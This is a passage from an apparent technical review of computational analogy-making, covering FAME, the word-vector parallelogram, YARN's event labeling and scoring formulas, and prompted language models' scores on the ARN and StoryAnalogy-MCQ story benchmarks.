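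To compare two pairs of entities, FAME computes an embedding for each phrase describing how the entities in a pair are related, then the cosine similarity between every phrase for one pair and every phrase for the other. It discards very common word sequences and weak similarities. It then groups phrases with nearly the same meaning, so that "revolves around" and "circles around" don't count twice. The similarity between two groups is that of their closest phrases. FAME matches the groups one to one to maximize total similarity, and uses that total as the similarity of the two relations. This method gives higher scores to pairs that share several different relations. "Revolve around" and "attracted to" together should match "orbit" and "drawn into" better than they match "revolve around" and "orbit", which don't describe attraction.

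FAME builds the mapping by beam search, which follows only the most promising options. It begins with the best matches between two entities on each side, then extends the 20 best partial mappings by one entity at each step until the score stops rising. Unlike LRME, it can leave entities unmatched, which makes the search much larger. Two sets of seven entities allow 5,040 complete mappings, but about 130,900 if some entities can be left unmatched.

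Jacob and colleagues tested FAME on 80 problems with two entities on each side, half of them near analogies and half far. It solved 85% of the near analogies and 77.5% of the far ones. Guessing would solve 50% if every entity had to have a partner, and 33.3% under FAME's rules, which let entities go without one. On 36 larger versions of the far problems, with 3.3 entities per side on average, FAME got the whole mapping right 77.8% of the time. Guessing would do so 13.1% of the time if every entity had to have a partner, and 2.2% under FAME's rules. In a separate test with ten problems, FAME solved nine, and people averaged 70.2%. One of those problems maps water flow to heat transfer, and 15% of the participants swapped the partners of water and pressure, perhaps because people often think of water and temperature together.

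Jacob and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 with four solved examples. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than FAME on the small problems, with 88% or 92% on the near ones, depending on the prompt, and 80% on the far ones. But it fell to 44% or 58% on the larger versions, and sometimes returned something that was not a valid mapping. The small problems were on the web, so the model may have seen them in training, while the larger ones were new. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. FAME's scores depended heavily on a language model too. Without GPT-3 as a source of relations, FAME dropped to 57.5% on the near problems, 50% on the far ones and 66.7% on the larger ones.

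Many of FAME's errors came from missing or false relations (one source included "a footballer can iron"). Others came from the embeddings, which give "produce" and "is produced by" a high similarity score although the two phrases put the entities in opposite roles. SME cannot make this mistake if the description is well written, because each statement specifies the order of its objects.

### How demanding these tests are

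| System | Test | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRME | Turney's 20 problems (share of terms) | 91.5% | About 15% |
| PAM | Turney's 20 problems (share of terms) | 85% | About 15% |
| PAM | 132 three-word problems (whole mapping) | 83% | About 17% |
| Sultan and Shahaf's method | Procedural texts | 87% | No fixed rate |
| FAME | 80 two-entity problems (whole mapping) | 81.2% | 50%, or 33.3% if entities can go unpaired |
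| FAME | 36 larger problems (whole mapping) | 77.8% | 13.1%, or 2.2% if entities can go unpaired |

The scores look strong, but the problems are small, with at most nine terms per list. Except in Sultan and Shahaf's work, a person also chose the entities in advance and left out everything irrelevant. Turney conceded that the person who prepares LRME's lists may still do more of the work than the program, which was also the complaint about SME. PAM can process short texts by selecting frequent words and linking those that share a sentence, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this still takes some human intervention.

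These tests also involve a different task from the story benchmarks. Turney's problems, PAM's three-word sets and FAME's problems all start from two analogous sides, and the program has to find the right pairs. In ARN and StoryAnalogy-MCQ, the true analogy's mapping also has to score higher than a distractor's. A program could find every correct pair in the breakup story and still choose the workplace story because the workplace story's pairs score higher. Of the results above, only Sultan and Shahaf's search through a large collection tests whether a program can rank true analogies above distractors.

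The systems also don't cover every kind of relation. Jacob and colleagues ran FAME on 101 questions from Chinese civil service exams, and it found the right mapping for 68.3%. About three-quarters of the failures involved relations that FAME cannot represent. Some of these relations connect three things at once, as when a soldier and a doctor combine into a military doctor. Others depend on a shared attribute, such as two things both being containers for tea.

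### Word analogies as parallelograms

A simpler way to compare relations with embeddings uses subtraction. In four-word analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that a relation is the step from one point to another in a space of meanings. If words are lists of numbers, the step from A to B is B − A. To complete "A is to B as C is to what?", one takes the same step from C:

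D = B − A + C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3) and king at (4, 1). The step from man to woman is (0, 2), and adding it to king gives (4, 3), which is where queen should be. The four points form a parallelogram. In 2013, researchers showed that word2vec embeddings could solve such analogies this way, and the "king − man + woman" example became famous.

Later work found that the method often succeeds for other reasons. As Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, recount, the computed point often lies closest to one of the three input words, so "queen" comes out on top only because programs exclude "king", "man" and "woman" from the possible answers. Another study found that the similarities among the three given words largely predict which analogies the method gets right. The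 arithmetic helps to explain this. If all the lists have length 1, ranking candidates by their similarity to B − A + C is the same as ranking them by

cos(D, B) + cos(D, C) − cos(D, A)

A word can therefore score highest simply by being close to "king" and "woman" and less close to "man". "Queen" would score well even if the step from "man" to "woman" were nothing like the step from "king" to "queen".

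The usual benchmarks partly hid this weakness because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, they consist largely of grammatical patterns, such as "member" and "members" with "fact" and "facts". Anyone who sees "try" and "trying" can complete the pattern for the made-up verb "zoop" without knowing what it means. The method is less reliable on more distant relations. When Lu and colleagues used differences between word embeddings as PAM's relations, accuracy on Turney's problems was 77%, the same as when PAM used no relations.

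In 2020, Joshua Peterson, Dawn Chen and Thomas Griffiths cast doubt on the parallelogram as a theory of human thought. They found that closeness to the third word, C, predicted people's completions better than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues, a group at Princeton that includes Griffiths, asked whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, each of which answered every problem 40 times. The models whose sizes were public had 27 billion to 671 billion parameters. For a subset of the problems, people then rated from 1 to 7 how similar the relation between C and D was to the one between A and B.

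Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's answers, but only by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. Most of this gap came from a long tail of weak human answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side, no model was rated higher than people, and two were rated lower.

A model's advantage over people in the ratings was larger on problems where its answers fitted the parallelogram better in GloVe, a 2014 set of word embeddings. Closeness to C didn't predict higher ratings, and in some analyses it predicted lower ones. Less common words were also rated higher, but the parallelogram still predicted ratings after accounting for this. Judged by average rank, closeness to C was better than the parallelogram at predicting which answers people and models gave. But that average depends heavily on a few badly missed answers, and the parallelogram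 did better among the top-ranked candidates.

Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms inside four of the models, whose internal activations they could read. Parallelogram fit in those activations predicted people's ratings much less well than fit in GloVe did. They conclude that the parallelogram may describe what makes a word analogy good without describing how people or models produce one. The description is also rough, since an answer's fit explains only about 6% of the variation in ratings even after the researchers adjusted GloVe to fit parallelograms better. That adjustment raised the correlation between fit and rating from 0.16 to 0.24.

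A four-word analogy (A is to B as C is to D) also tests very little of mapping. The format already pairs A with C and B with D, which leaves only one relation to compare. Mapping one story onto another requires finding the pairs and making many relations agree.

### Comparing parts, or comparing how they relate

Turney gives two formulas, one measuring how similar the parts are and the other how similar the relations between them are. Only methods that compare relations can find structure rather than approximate it. On many problems the two formulas give the same answer, because things that play similar roles are often similar themselves. In those cases, a method that compares only the parts can appear to detect structure if its embeddings are good.

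They give different mappings when similar things play different roles. Lu and colleagues modeled a 1986 experiment in which Gentner and Cecile Toupin had children act out a story with toy animals and then repeat it with different animals. In one version, a seagull, a cat and a walrus replaced a seal, a penguin and a dog, in that order. A parts score would pair the seal with the walrus and the penguin with the seagull, but the events of the story pair the seal with the seagull. Children did worse on this version than when the matching animals looked alike, and the drop was larger for younger children.

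In stories, the parts can be whole events, which makes the distinction less obvious. "Johnny's boss offered a raise" contains a relation between Johnny and his boss. A program that compares events one by one, such as YARN, which adapts FAME to pair events instead of entities, therefore compares some relations. It can still miss the relations between events, such as which one caused which. In the stories about the sailor who wants leave, the two candidates differ only in causal order, so adding up the similarity of matching events gives them nearly the same total.

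One remedy is to add the missing structure to the parts. *Why Do We Need Neuro-Symbolic AI to Model Pragmatic Analogies?* (Wijesiriwardene, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this, without experiments, by comparing the Trojan horse to a cyberattack. Pairing the citizens of Troy with a company's employees explains little. Pairing "gives access to" with "accepts" explains a bit more, but the two relations don't look alike out of context. The analogy becomes clear when a label such as "naive behavior" covers both the citizens who let the horse in and the employee who accepts a harmless-looking attachment. A program that compares these labels still compares parts, but each part now represents a small piece of structure.

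## How a story is abstracted and mapped in YARN

In YARN (Yielding Abstractions for Reasoning in Narratives), a language model describes the events of each story in general terms and an algorithm pairs them. Khojasteh and colleagues divided the work this way because they expected the descriptions to capture a story's structure, so that the algorithm would only have to match them. Judging by their formulas, the algorithm relies heavily on the descriptions for structure because it adds almost none of its own.

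### From a story to event phrases

The language model is either Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta. Its first task is to split a story into event phrases. The prompt defines an event broadly, as the smallest separate piece of information about an action, state, fact, intention or reason. Each phrase has to make sense on its own, two clauses should give two phrases, and the full list should be enough to reconstruct the story. The model also has to write out negations in full, as "did not" and not "didn't". Johnny's story might give this list:

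- Johnny had too many projects
- Johnny had too many short deadlines
- Johnny was stressed
- Johnny kept working hard
- Johnny's boss noticed his hard work
- Johnny's boss offered him a raise
- Johnny's boss offered him a choice of projects

Only the first of these phrases comes from Khojasteh and colleagues. The others apply their rules to the text that Sourati and colleagues print.

Stories don't always tell events in the order they happened. The breakup story, for example, opens with "she had been devastated when the relationship ended", which puts the effect before the cause. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore ask the model, in a separate prompt, to number the events by time. They use the numbers to keep the general descriptions consistent with the course of the story.

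Event phrases are a compromise between whole sentences, which keep the context but often contain several events, and formal graphs of who did what to whom, which separate the events but lose much of the wording. Khojasteh and colleagues also tried answer set programming, a logical notation that lets a program reason about facts and rules. The models wrote well-formed statements in it, but the researchers found no good way to express an event's more general meaning.

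### Four kinds of label

Event phrases contain names and setting details, and each describes its event in isolation. YARN therefore has the model label the events at four levels, which Khojasteh and colleagues call abstractions. The levels draw on Karen Sullivan's 2023 account of framing, which separates what words mean from how people organize and evaluate a situation.

A conceptual label describes a type of event in two words. The root names the core of the event and the modifier adds context, so "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks-workload", with "workload" as the root. The format resembles that of FrameNet, a hand-built database of typical situations and their participants. But the model can choose any words, because FrameNet covers too few of the events in these stories and models assigned its categories unreliably in early tests. The model can also generalize each label a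 second time. In their main comparison, Khojasteh and colleagues used only the roots of the first-round labels, which removes the modifier's reference to the setting.

An evaluative label combines an event's role in the story with whether it is good or bad for the protagonist. An action is something someone does, an outcome is a condition that results from earlier events, and a state is a condition that does not. This gives nine possible labels:

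| | Good for the protagonist | Bad for the protagonist | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Esse (Latin for "to be") | Struggle | Neutral state |
| Action | Effort | Indifference | Neutral action |
| Outcome | Gain | Loss | Neutral outcome |

A narrative arc label places the event in one of five stages: background, main event, challenge, action or conclusion. Only the main event is required, since a short story may have no background or challenge.

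The model writes a single stage label for all the events in one narrative stage, so Johnny's raise and his choice of projects might together become "recognition". It can then write one label for the whole story, using only the stage, arc and evaluative labels as input. Excluding the story itself keeps names and settings out of this label.

The next table shows how the first three kinds of label might apply to Johnny's story. "Tasks-workload" is an example from Khojasteh and colleagues, and the other labels are illustrations.

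| Event phrase | Conceptual | Evaluative | Narrative arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny had too many projects | tasks-workload | Struggle | Main event |
| Johnny was stressed | work-strain | Struggle or Loss | Challenge |
| Johnny kept working hard | work-persistence | Effort | Action |
| Johnny's boss offered him a raise | work-reward | Gain | Conclusion |

The evaluative labels match Johnny's story with the breakup story and distinguish it from the workplace story. Johnny's story and the breakup story both run from trouble through some effort to a gain. In the workplace story, a man asks for a raise after ten years of hard work and his boss refuses, which is labeled a loss. He then decides to slack off, which is labeled indifference.

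These labels capture some of the story's causal structure, because calling the raise an outcome implies that something earlier caused it. But they don't identify the cause. Two stories could both mention hard work and flattery, with hard work earning the raise in one and flattery earning it in the other. YARN could abstract both as an effort followed by a gain. In Gentner's terms, it rewrites the relation between the raise and its cause as an attribute of the raise alone.

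### Scoring and searching

The algorithm takes two events from the base and two from a candidate, and scores how well they match. Each such combination is a local mapping. If it pairs base event a with candidate event c, and base event b with candidate event d, its score is the mean of two cosine similarities:

local score = ½ [cos(a, c) + cos(b, d)]

Here a, b, c and d are the embeddings of the events' descriptions, which YARN computes with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The four descriptions must be all event phrases, all conceptual labels or all stage labels.

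YARN doesn't pair events by their evaluative or arc labels alone, because there are so few different labels that many pairs would score the same. It can use them as soft constraints instead. The formula then averages four similarities, two between the descriptions and two between their labels:

local score = ¼ [cos(a, c) + cos(label of a, label of c) + cos(b, d) + cos(label of b, label of d)]

A matching label contributes the maximum of 1. A different label contributes less, but the pair can still match. Suppose that "reward" has a similarity of 0.5 to "refusal" and 0.4 to "anniversary". Without constraints, Johnny's raise would match the refused raise better than the couple's anniversary. With evaluative labels, the anniversary shares the label "Gain" and scores (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.70. The refusal has the label "Loss", so it would score higher only if the embeddings of "gain" and "loss" had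 a similarity above 0.9.

The constraint therefore works here unless the two words have almost identical embeddings. Using text embeddings to measure the distances between nine fixed categories is still an odd choice, since the designers could have set the distances by hand. "Gain" and "loss" are opposites that appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may well be closer than those of "gain" and "effort".

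To match whole stories, YARN scores every possible local mapping and sorts them from best to worst. Two stories with seven events each have 21 pairs of events per story, which makes 441 local mappings if each pair keeps its original order. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It takes one of the highest-scoring local mappings as a starting point, which fixes partners for two base events.
2. It goes down the rest of the list and adds every local mapping that is compatible with the partners it has already fixed. A local mapping is incompatible if it would give any event a second partner.
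3. It adds up the scores of all the local mappings it has included.
4. It repeats this from the other starting points and keeps the highest total.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never undoes a match, so an early match that looks good can block better ones. To reduce this risk, Khojasteh and colleagues used three starting points for ARN and two for StoryAnalogy-MCQ, whose stories are about a quarter as long.

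### A worked example

Take three events from Johnny's story with the roots "workload", "persistence" and "reward". From the breakup story, take the end of the relationship, the friend who persuades the woman to go to the party, and the couple's second anniversary, with the roots "heartbreak", "encouragement" and "anniversary". Suppose that their cosine similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

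| | Heartbreak | Encouragement | Anniversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Persistence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A reader would match the events in order, pairing the raise with the lasting relationship. This is a little difficult for YARN because, in the table, "reward" is closer to "encouragement" than to "anniversary".

With three events on each side, there are nine local mappings that keep the events in order. The best one pairs workload with heartbreak and reward with encouragement, and scores (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. The search goes as follows from the three highest-scoring starting points:

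| Starting point | Local mappings added later | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Workload–heartbreak and reward–encouragement (0.55) | Workload–heartbreak and persistence–anniversary (0.35) | 0.90 |
| Workload–heartbreak and reward–anniversary (0.45) | Workload–heartbreak and persistence–encouragement (0.40); persistence–encouragement and reward–anniversary (0.35) | 1.20 |
| Workload–heartbreak and persistence–encouragement (0.40) | Workload–heartbreak and reward–anniversary (0.45); persistence–encouragement and reward–anniversary (0.35) | 1.20 |

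From the first starting point, the search maps "reward" to the wrong counterpart and can add only one more local mapping. The other two starting points lead to the mapping a reader would choose, and YARN keeps their total of 1.20. It would then repeat the process with the workplace story and compare the totals.

### What the total measures

The total has a simple form when the mapping keeps all the events in order. Suppose the final mapping pairs k events, with similarities s₁ to s_k. Any two of these pairs form a local mapping, and the search includes all of them, because none can conflict with a mapping that already contains its pairs. Each event pair therefore appears in k − 1 local mappings and contributes half its similarity to each:

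total = (k − 1)/2 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

In the example, k is 3 and the similarities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so the total is 1 × 1.2 = 1.20, as before. With soft constraints, the formula is the same, but each similarity is the average of the description similarity and the label similarity.

The sum in brackets is Turney's parts score from the previous section, which ignores relations. Although YARN takes events two at a time, its local score compares base event a with candidate event c, and b with d. It never compares how a relates to b with how c relates to d. If the raise came because of the hard work in one story and in spite of it in the other, the local score would be the same unless the labels differed. Any sensitivity to causes has to come from the language model's labels.

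The order of events might still matter, depending on how the program builds its pairs. The printed description lists each story's pairs in one order only, with the first event paired with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. With such a list, no local mapping can match two base events with two candidate events that occur in the opposite order, so a mapping that reverses a pair earns nothing for it. This is why the first starting point in the example reached only 0.90.

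But Khojasteh and colleagues also write that their global mapping procedure is the same as that of FAME, which Jacob and colleagues designed to compare a base pair with target pairs in both orders. If the YARN program does the same, the search can add the crossed local mapping, persistence–anniversary with reward–encouragement, which scores (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.40. The total for the first starting point then rises to 1.30, above the correct mapping's 1.20, so the program would match Johnny's raise with a friend's encouragement and his persistence with an anniversary.

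If YARN uses both orders, its total depends only on the parts score and the number of events, so shuffling the events in a candidate story would not change it. If it uses only one order, YARN gives slightly higher scores to stories that unfold in the same sequence. This would help with the stories about the sailor and the captain, where the wrong candidate has nearly the same events in a different causal order, although sequence is only a rough proxy for cause. It's also unclear whether "order" means the order in which the story tells its events or the order in which they happened, which differ in the breakup story.

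The number of events is a more serious problem. If the average similarity of the matched events is m, the sum in brackets is k × m, so the total is

total = k(k − 1)/2 × m

The multiplier is 3 for three matched events, 6 for four, 10 for five and 15 for six. Three matches that average 0.9 give a total of 2.7 (3 × 0.9), while four that average 0.5 give 3.0 (6 × 0.5). A candidate story can therefore win because it has more events to match, even if each matches less well.

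The base story limits this effect because each event can have only one partner. Having more events than the base only gives a candidate a wider choice of partners. The bias arises when at least one candidate has fewer events than the base. In the ARN item about Maria's perfume, the base has about six events. The right answer, about the buddies and their treasure, has at least as many, while the distractor is a single sentence with about four. Six matches give 15 local mappings and four give 6, so the distractor's matches would have to be two and a half times as similar on average to outscore the right answer's. Here the bias favors the right answer, and it may do so in other items with a near analogy, since GPT-3.5 was told to write four to eight sentences. On far analogies, crowd workers wrote both candidates, so differences in length are more likely to add noise.

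Some preference for larger mappings makes sense, because a candidate that matches all of the base has more in common with it than one that matches half. The Structure-Mapping Engine also rewards larger structures, but it rewards connected relations, while YARN rewards any extra event, connected or not. Dividing the total by the number of local mappings would remove the preference for larger mappings, but then a candidate that matched two events very well and ignored the other five would win. A compromise would be to average over all the base's events and count an unmatched event as zero.

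Neither the main text nor the appendix describes such an adjustment. Khojasteh and colleagues have released their code, which could include one or treat reversed pairs differently, so both points are certain only for the formulas as printed.

The formula also explains a failure that the appendix reports. When k is 1, the total is zero, because a local mapping needs two events on each side. This happens mainly when YARN uses stage labels on StoryAnalogy-MCQ, where a two-sentence story can shrink to a single stage. YARN then picks at random, as it does when two candidates have equal totals. Khojasteh and colleagues link the weak results of stage labels on that test to this problem. To avoid it, they tried pairing stages directly by their arc labels and scoring the pairs with natural language inference, and they found the results promising, especially for far analogies.

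### How YARN differs from FAME

FAME, the program that maps one list of entities onto another, is YARN's closest ancestor. These are the main differences:

| | FAME | YARN |
|---|---|---|
| What it pairs | Entities, such as "sun" and "nucleus" | Events or their labels |
| What it compares | Phrases for the relation between two entities | The events themselves |
| Weak similarities | Count as zero | Count in full, as far as the printed formula shows |
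| How it extends a mapping | One entity at a time, from the 20 best partial mappings | Down a fixed list of local mappings, from two or three starting points |
| What it uses the total for | Choosing among mappings of the same two lists | Also for choosing among candidate stories |

YARN, like FAME, sums over pairs of pairs, but its most important change is that it compares the parts themselves instead of the relations between them. In FAME, two pairs of entities add nothing to the total if the program finds no similar relations between them, however similar the entities are. Khojasteh and colleagues justify the change by pointing to the labels, which they designed to hold the structural information.

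YARN also takes from FAME a total that grows with the number of matches. This does little harm in FAME, which uses the total only to choose the best of many mappings between two given lists, since more matched entities with similar relations usually mean a better mapping. Jacob and colleagues also count at most three groups of relations for each comparison, so that a pair of entities with many recorded relations can't dominate. YARN also uses the total to decide which of several stories matches the base best, and these stories can differ in length.

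The two searches also differ more than the phrase "same procedure" suggests. FAME can recover from a poor start as long as a better option remains among its 20 partial mappings, and it stops when adding another entity would not improve the score. YARN settles on two partners at the start and continues until nothing compatible is left, so it also pairs events that have little to do with each other. Khojasteh and colleagues propose replacing the greedy search with an algorithm that guarantees the best overall mapping. This would fix some wrong pairings but would still maximize the same score.

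### Errors in splitting and labeling

YARN works in separate steps, so researchers can inspect the output of each one. Khojasteh and colleagues did this and describe errors at every step, but they don't report how often each type occurs or how many wrong answers it causes. They found four types of error in splitting stories into events and call these errors infrequent.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
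| The model leaves out an event | It extracts "Maria thinks of Jucy" but not that Jucy should be content |
| It changes a detail | "Neighbor had just graduated from school" becomes "Worker had just graduated from school" |
| It repeats an event | "Flower wilted faster than others" and "Flower wilted faster than morning pollinated flowers" |
| It invents an event | A husband realizes that his wife is the better partner, and the model adds that he decided to be with her |

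These errors probably differ in how much they matter. Changing a neighbor into a worker should do little harm, because a conceptual label for either phrase would be something like "graduation". The repeated event is more serious than it looks, because the duplicate can match a second event in the other story and increase the number of matches. The missing event may be the most harmful of the four, because it says that Jucy should be content. This is the story's moral, and in ARN, stories are analogous if they share a moral. Without it, YARN has to find the analogy from the remaining events, which involve a perfume, an ungrateful friend and a gift from abroad.

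Labeling is harder than splitting, and Khojasteh and colleagues found three recurring problems with it. One is that the label sometimes stays too close to the original wording. For the second anniversary in the breakup story, the model produced "relationship-anniversary", although the event's role in the story is to show that things have turned out well. A label such as "success" would match Johnny's raise much better. In the invented numbers above, "reward" is closer to "encouragement" than to "anniversary", so a single label that is too literal can mislead the search.

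In other cases the label is general but misses the purpose of the event. The model labeled "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", which is accurate, but in the story Lily uses humor to get through a difficulty. A story in which someone overcomes a difficulty without speaking would not match "speech". Making the label more general is not enough, because the model has to choose the right aspect of the event to generalize. A joke is a kind of speech, a kind of entertainment and a way to rescue a situation, and only the rest of the story shows which of these is relevant.

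The third problem is with causes. A phrase such as "my jacket tore apart" describes a state if the story begins with it and an outcome if something earlier in the story caused it. The model often chose the wrong role, and it also misjudged whether events were good or bad for the protagonist. Johnny's stress can similarly pass for a state, but it follows from his workload. These mistakes matter more in YARN than they would in a system that also compared causal links directly, because YARN records causes only in the labels. The errors persisted even though Khojasteh and colleagues gave the models detailed definitions and had them write a short explanation before each label. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so these findings may not generalize to much larger models.

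Even a better model would have difficulty choosing labels, because YARN labels each story without seeing the other. The most useful label for an event depends on what it is compared with. Johnny's raise is "reward" next to a story about a prize, "recognition" next to one about an overlooked artist, and "a good ending" next to the breakup story. Four kinds of label raise the chance that one suits the comparison, but the tested setups use at most two at a time, a description and a constraint. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest labeling both stories together in future work. This might produce better matches, but a model asked to find common labels might also find them for distractors.

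### Errors in comparing the labels

YARN can make mistakes even when its labels are correct, because cosine similarity often fails to separate opposites such as "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work". In Johnny's item, this error favors the wrong story, in which hard work ends in a refused raise.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in different embedding models. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about funding for Fulbright grants that differ only in whether the funding "may be" or "may very well be" available. Their similarity was 0.96. When the researchers negated one sentence so that they contradicted each other, the similarity rose to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem partly to the usual definition of sentence similarity, which depends mostly on topic and leaves out negation. By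 that definition, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are very similar because both are about the color of a horse.

The Fulbright sentences have dozens of words, so a negation changes only a small part of them. It changes a larger part of a short event phrase, so it may affect the similarity more. Using only the root of each conceptual label should help further, because "reward" and "rejection" no longer share the words "hard work". But even single words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, because people use them in similar contexts.

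A measure that recognized opposites would help with Johnny's item, but it would lower the right answer's score in items such as the one about the pastor and the devout father. An algorithm that pairs events by similarity can't count a contrast against an analogy in one item and for it in another. To do that, it would have to compare how the events within each story depend on one another, which YARN's local score doesn't do.

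## What prompted models do with the same stories

In YARN, the labels and the scoring formula determine what counts as a match. When a language model judges the stories directly, what counts depends on the wording of the question, and rewording it has sometimes changed scores more than switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries on ARN

In the 2024 paper that introduced ARN, Sourati and colleagues tested eleven language models, ranging from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, to open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They told each model that stories can correspond in "the high-level message they strive to convey", such as a moral principle, and asked which of two candidate stories made the better analogical mapping with the base story. These instructions nearly state ARN's own rule, which treats stories with the same proverb as analogous. The prompts in this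 first experiment contained no solved examples.

| Model (% correct) | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 21.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 89.9 | 81.3 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.9 | 81.4 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| UnifiedQA-11B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 74.6 |
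| Average of all eleven | 76.2 | 73.3 | 48.2 | 36.9 |

Sourati and colleagues report averages of 76.9%, 73.2%, 45.3% and 33.9%. The averages are lower on far analogies because they also include the embedding baseline, which scored 12.6% and 1% there.

When the analogy resembled the base, GPT-4 was nearly as accurate as people. In the hardest partition, it chose the lookalike story in about 180 of 254 items. Guessing would have split the items about evenly, so GPT-4 was choosing by resemblance, although the prompt asked about the message. It scored 57.1% on far analogies with far distractors, only slightly better than guessing. The distractors in that partition share little with the base, but the right answers tend to share even less.

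Larger models generally did better, but not always on far analogies. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, scored at least 17 points higher than the 7-billion version on near analogies but 6 to 8 points lower on far ones. The larger model was apparently better at using resemblance, which helps on near analogies but hurts on far ones.

UnifiedQA, a model tuned to answer questions, did best on the partition where all the other models did worst. Sourati and colleagues attribute this to its training on question formats like ARN's. They also ran every model with a prompt that asked for the most similar story instead of the best analogical mapping. UnifiedQA-11B's score on that partition fell from 74.6% to 52.9%, while its other scores moved by about four points at most, so the high score looks more like an accident of wording than a skill. GPT-4's score on the same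 partition fell from 29.1% to 17.7%, so it did respond differently to "analogous" and "similar", but the difference was only about 11 points.

The researchers tested which resemblances misled the models most by removing the distractors that shared a given element with the base, such as its characters or location, and measuring how much the scores rose. For every model except UnifiedQA-11B, shared actions were the most misleading, on both near and far analogies. All five kinds of overlap together misled the models more than any single kind did.

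The result about actions is notable because actions are relations in Gentner's terms. A model that wrongly picks the workplace story in Johnny's item has matched the hard work and the question of a raise as well as the office, but has missed that the events lead to the opposite result.

GPT-4 also had to explain its choices, and some of the explanations did not fit them. Sometimes it described the right story but named the wrong one. In other cases, it matched keywords or a general theme and missed the base story's point, or gave a message that suited its chosen story but not the base. The answer template probably contributed to this. GPT-4 had to name a story and then continue with "because", so its reasoning in the explanation could not affect the choice.

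### Solved examples and written reasoning

Sourati and colleagues then added two, four or six solved examples to the prompts for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, choosing the examples at random and averaging over three runs. On far analogies, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained close to ten points. On near analogies, they lost much of their advantage over guessing, though they regained part of it with more examples. GPT-4 also improved on far analogies and worsened on near ones, but only slightly.

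The examples may have taught the models to rely less on surface similarity, or the longer prompts may have made their answers more erratic. More erratic answers would pull every score toward 50%, lowering GPT-3.5's score on near analogies, which started at about 85%, and raising its score on far ones, which started at about 37%. A follow-up with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gives some support to the second explanation. Its examples were either all near analogies or all far ones, and both kinds raised scores on far analogies and lowered them on near ones. Near analogies seem unlikely to teach a model to ignore settings, because their right answer shares the base's setting.

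With chain-of-thought examples, in which the solver wrote down the proverb behind each story before choosing, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored up to 30 points higher on far analogies than with no examples (zero-shot). Pure guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's score by about 13 points and GPT-4's by about 6, so at least one of them was finding many more of the right answers. Scores on near analogies still fell below the zero-shot level, though by less than with plain examples. The best model still scored only about halfway between guessing and human performance.

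The 30-point gain is real, but it depends on what the models wrote. A model that states each story's proverb and compares the proverbs is applying ARN's labeling rule. The gain shows that these models could often work out a story's moral when told to, but made little use of this ability otherwise. It is not evidence that they matched the events of one story to those of another.

Solved examples did not always help. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, reports the scores that Cheng and colleagues obtained in 2023 on StoryAnalogy-MCQ, a set of story-level multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. ChatGPT scored 44.2% with no examples, 34.1% with one and 33.1% with three. GPT-3 scored 35.8%, 29.2% and 32.3% under the same conditions. All the correct answers are far analogies, so the scores should have risen if examples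 generally made models rely less on surface similarity.

### Asking for a message or for a mapping

Khojasteh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on ARN, used a different prompt for their YARN baseline. It contained event phrases instead of the stories' text and asked for an event-by-event comparison instead of a high-level message. The models were given no solved examples and either answered with only a number or reasoned in writing first.

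| Model and reply (% correct) | Near analogies (ARN) | Far analogies (ARN) | StoryAnalogy-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number only | 52 | 52 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | 79 | 42 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number only | 76 | 42 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written reasoning | 75 | 41 | 28 |

Written reasoning raised Qwen's score by 27 points on near analogies and lowered it by 10 on far ones, the reverse of its effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each ARN column covers 548 items, giving a margin of error of about four points either way, so the loss on far analogies is too large to be chance. Reasoning did not change Llama's results on ARN, and Llama's five-point gain on StoryAnalogy-MCQ could be chance. At most seven replies in any run broke the required format, and these were replaced with random answers.

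Oddly, Qwen initially scored 52% on both near and far analogies, so it was guessing or close to it, while Llama was already following surface similarity. After writing out its comparison, Qwen scored almost the same as Llama, in the high seventies on near analogies and about 42% on far ones. Comparing events one by one seems to have led both models back to surface similarity, since events from similar settings look alike.

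This would explain why chain-of-thought helped in one study and hurt in the other. Reasoning step by step meant stating a proverb in the ARN experiment and matching events in the YARN experiment. A proverb drops the setting, and ARN also uses proverbs to define its analogies. An event phrase keeps much of the setting, and in some ARN items the matching events are opposites, as in the stories of the pastor and the devout father. The two studies also differed in their models, the form of their stories and their use of solved examples, so comparing them can only suggest that the instruction was responsible.

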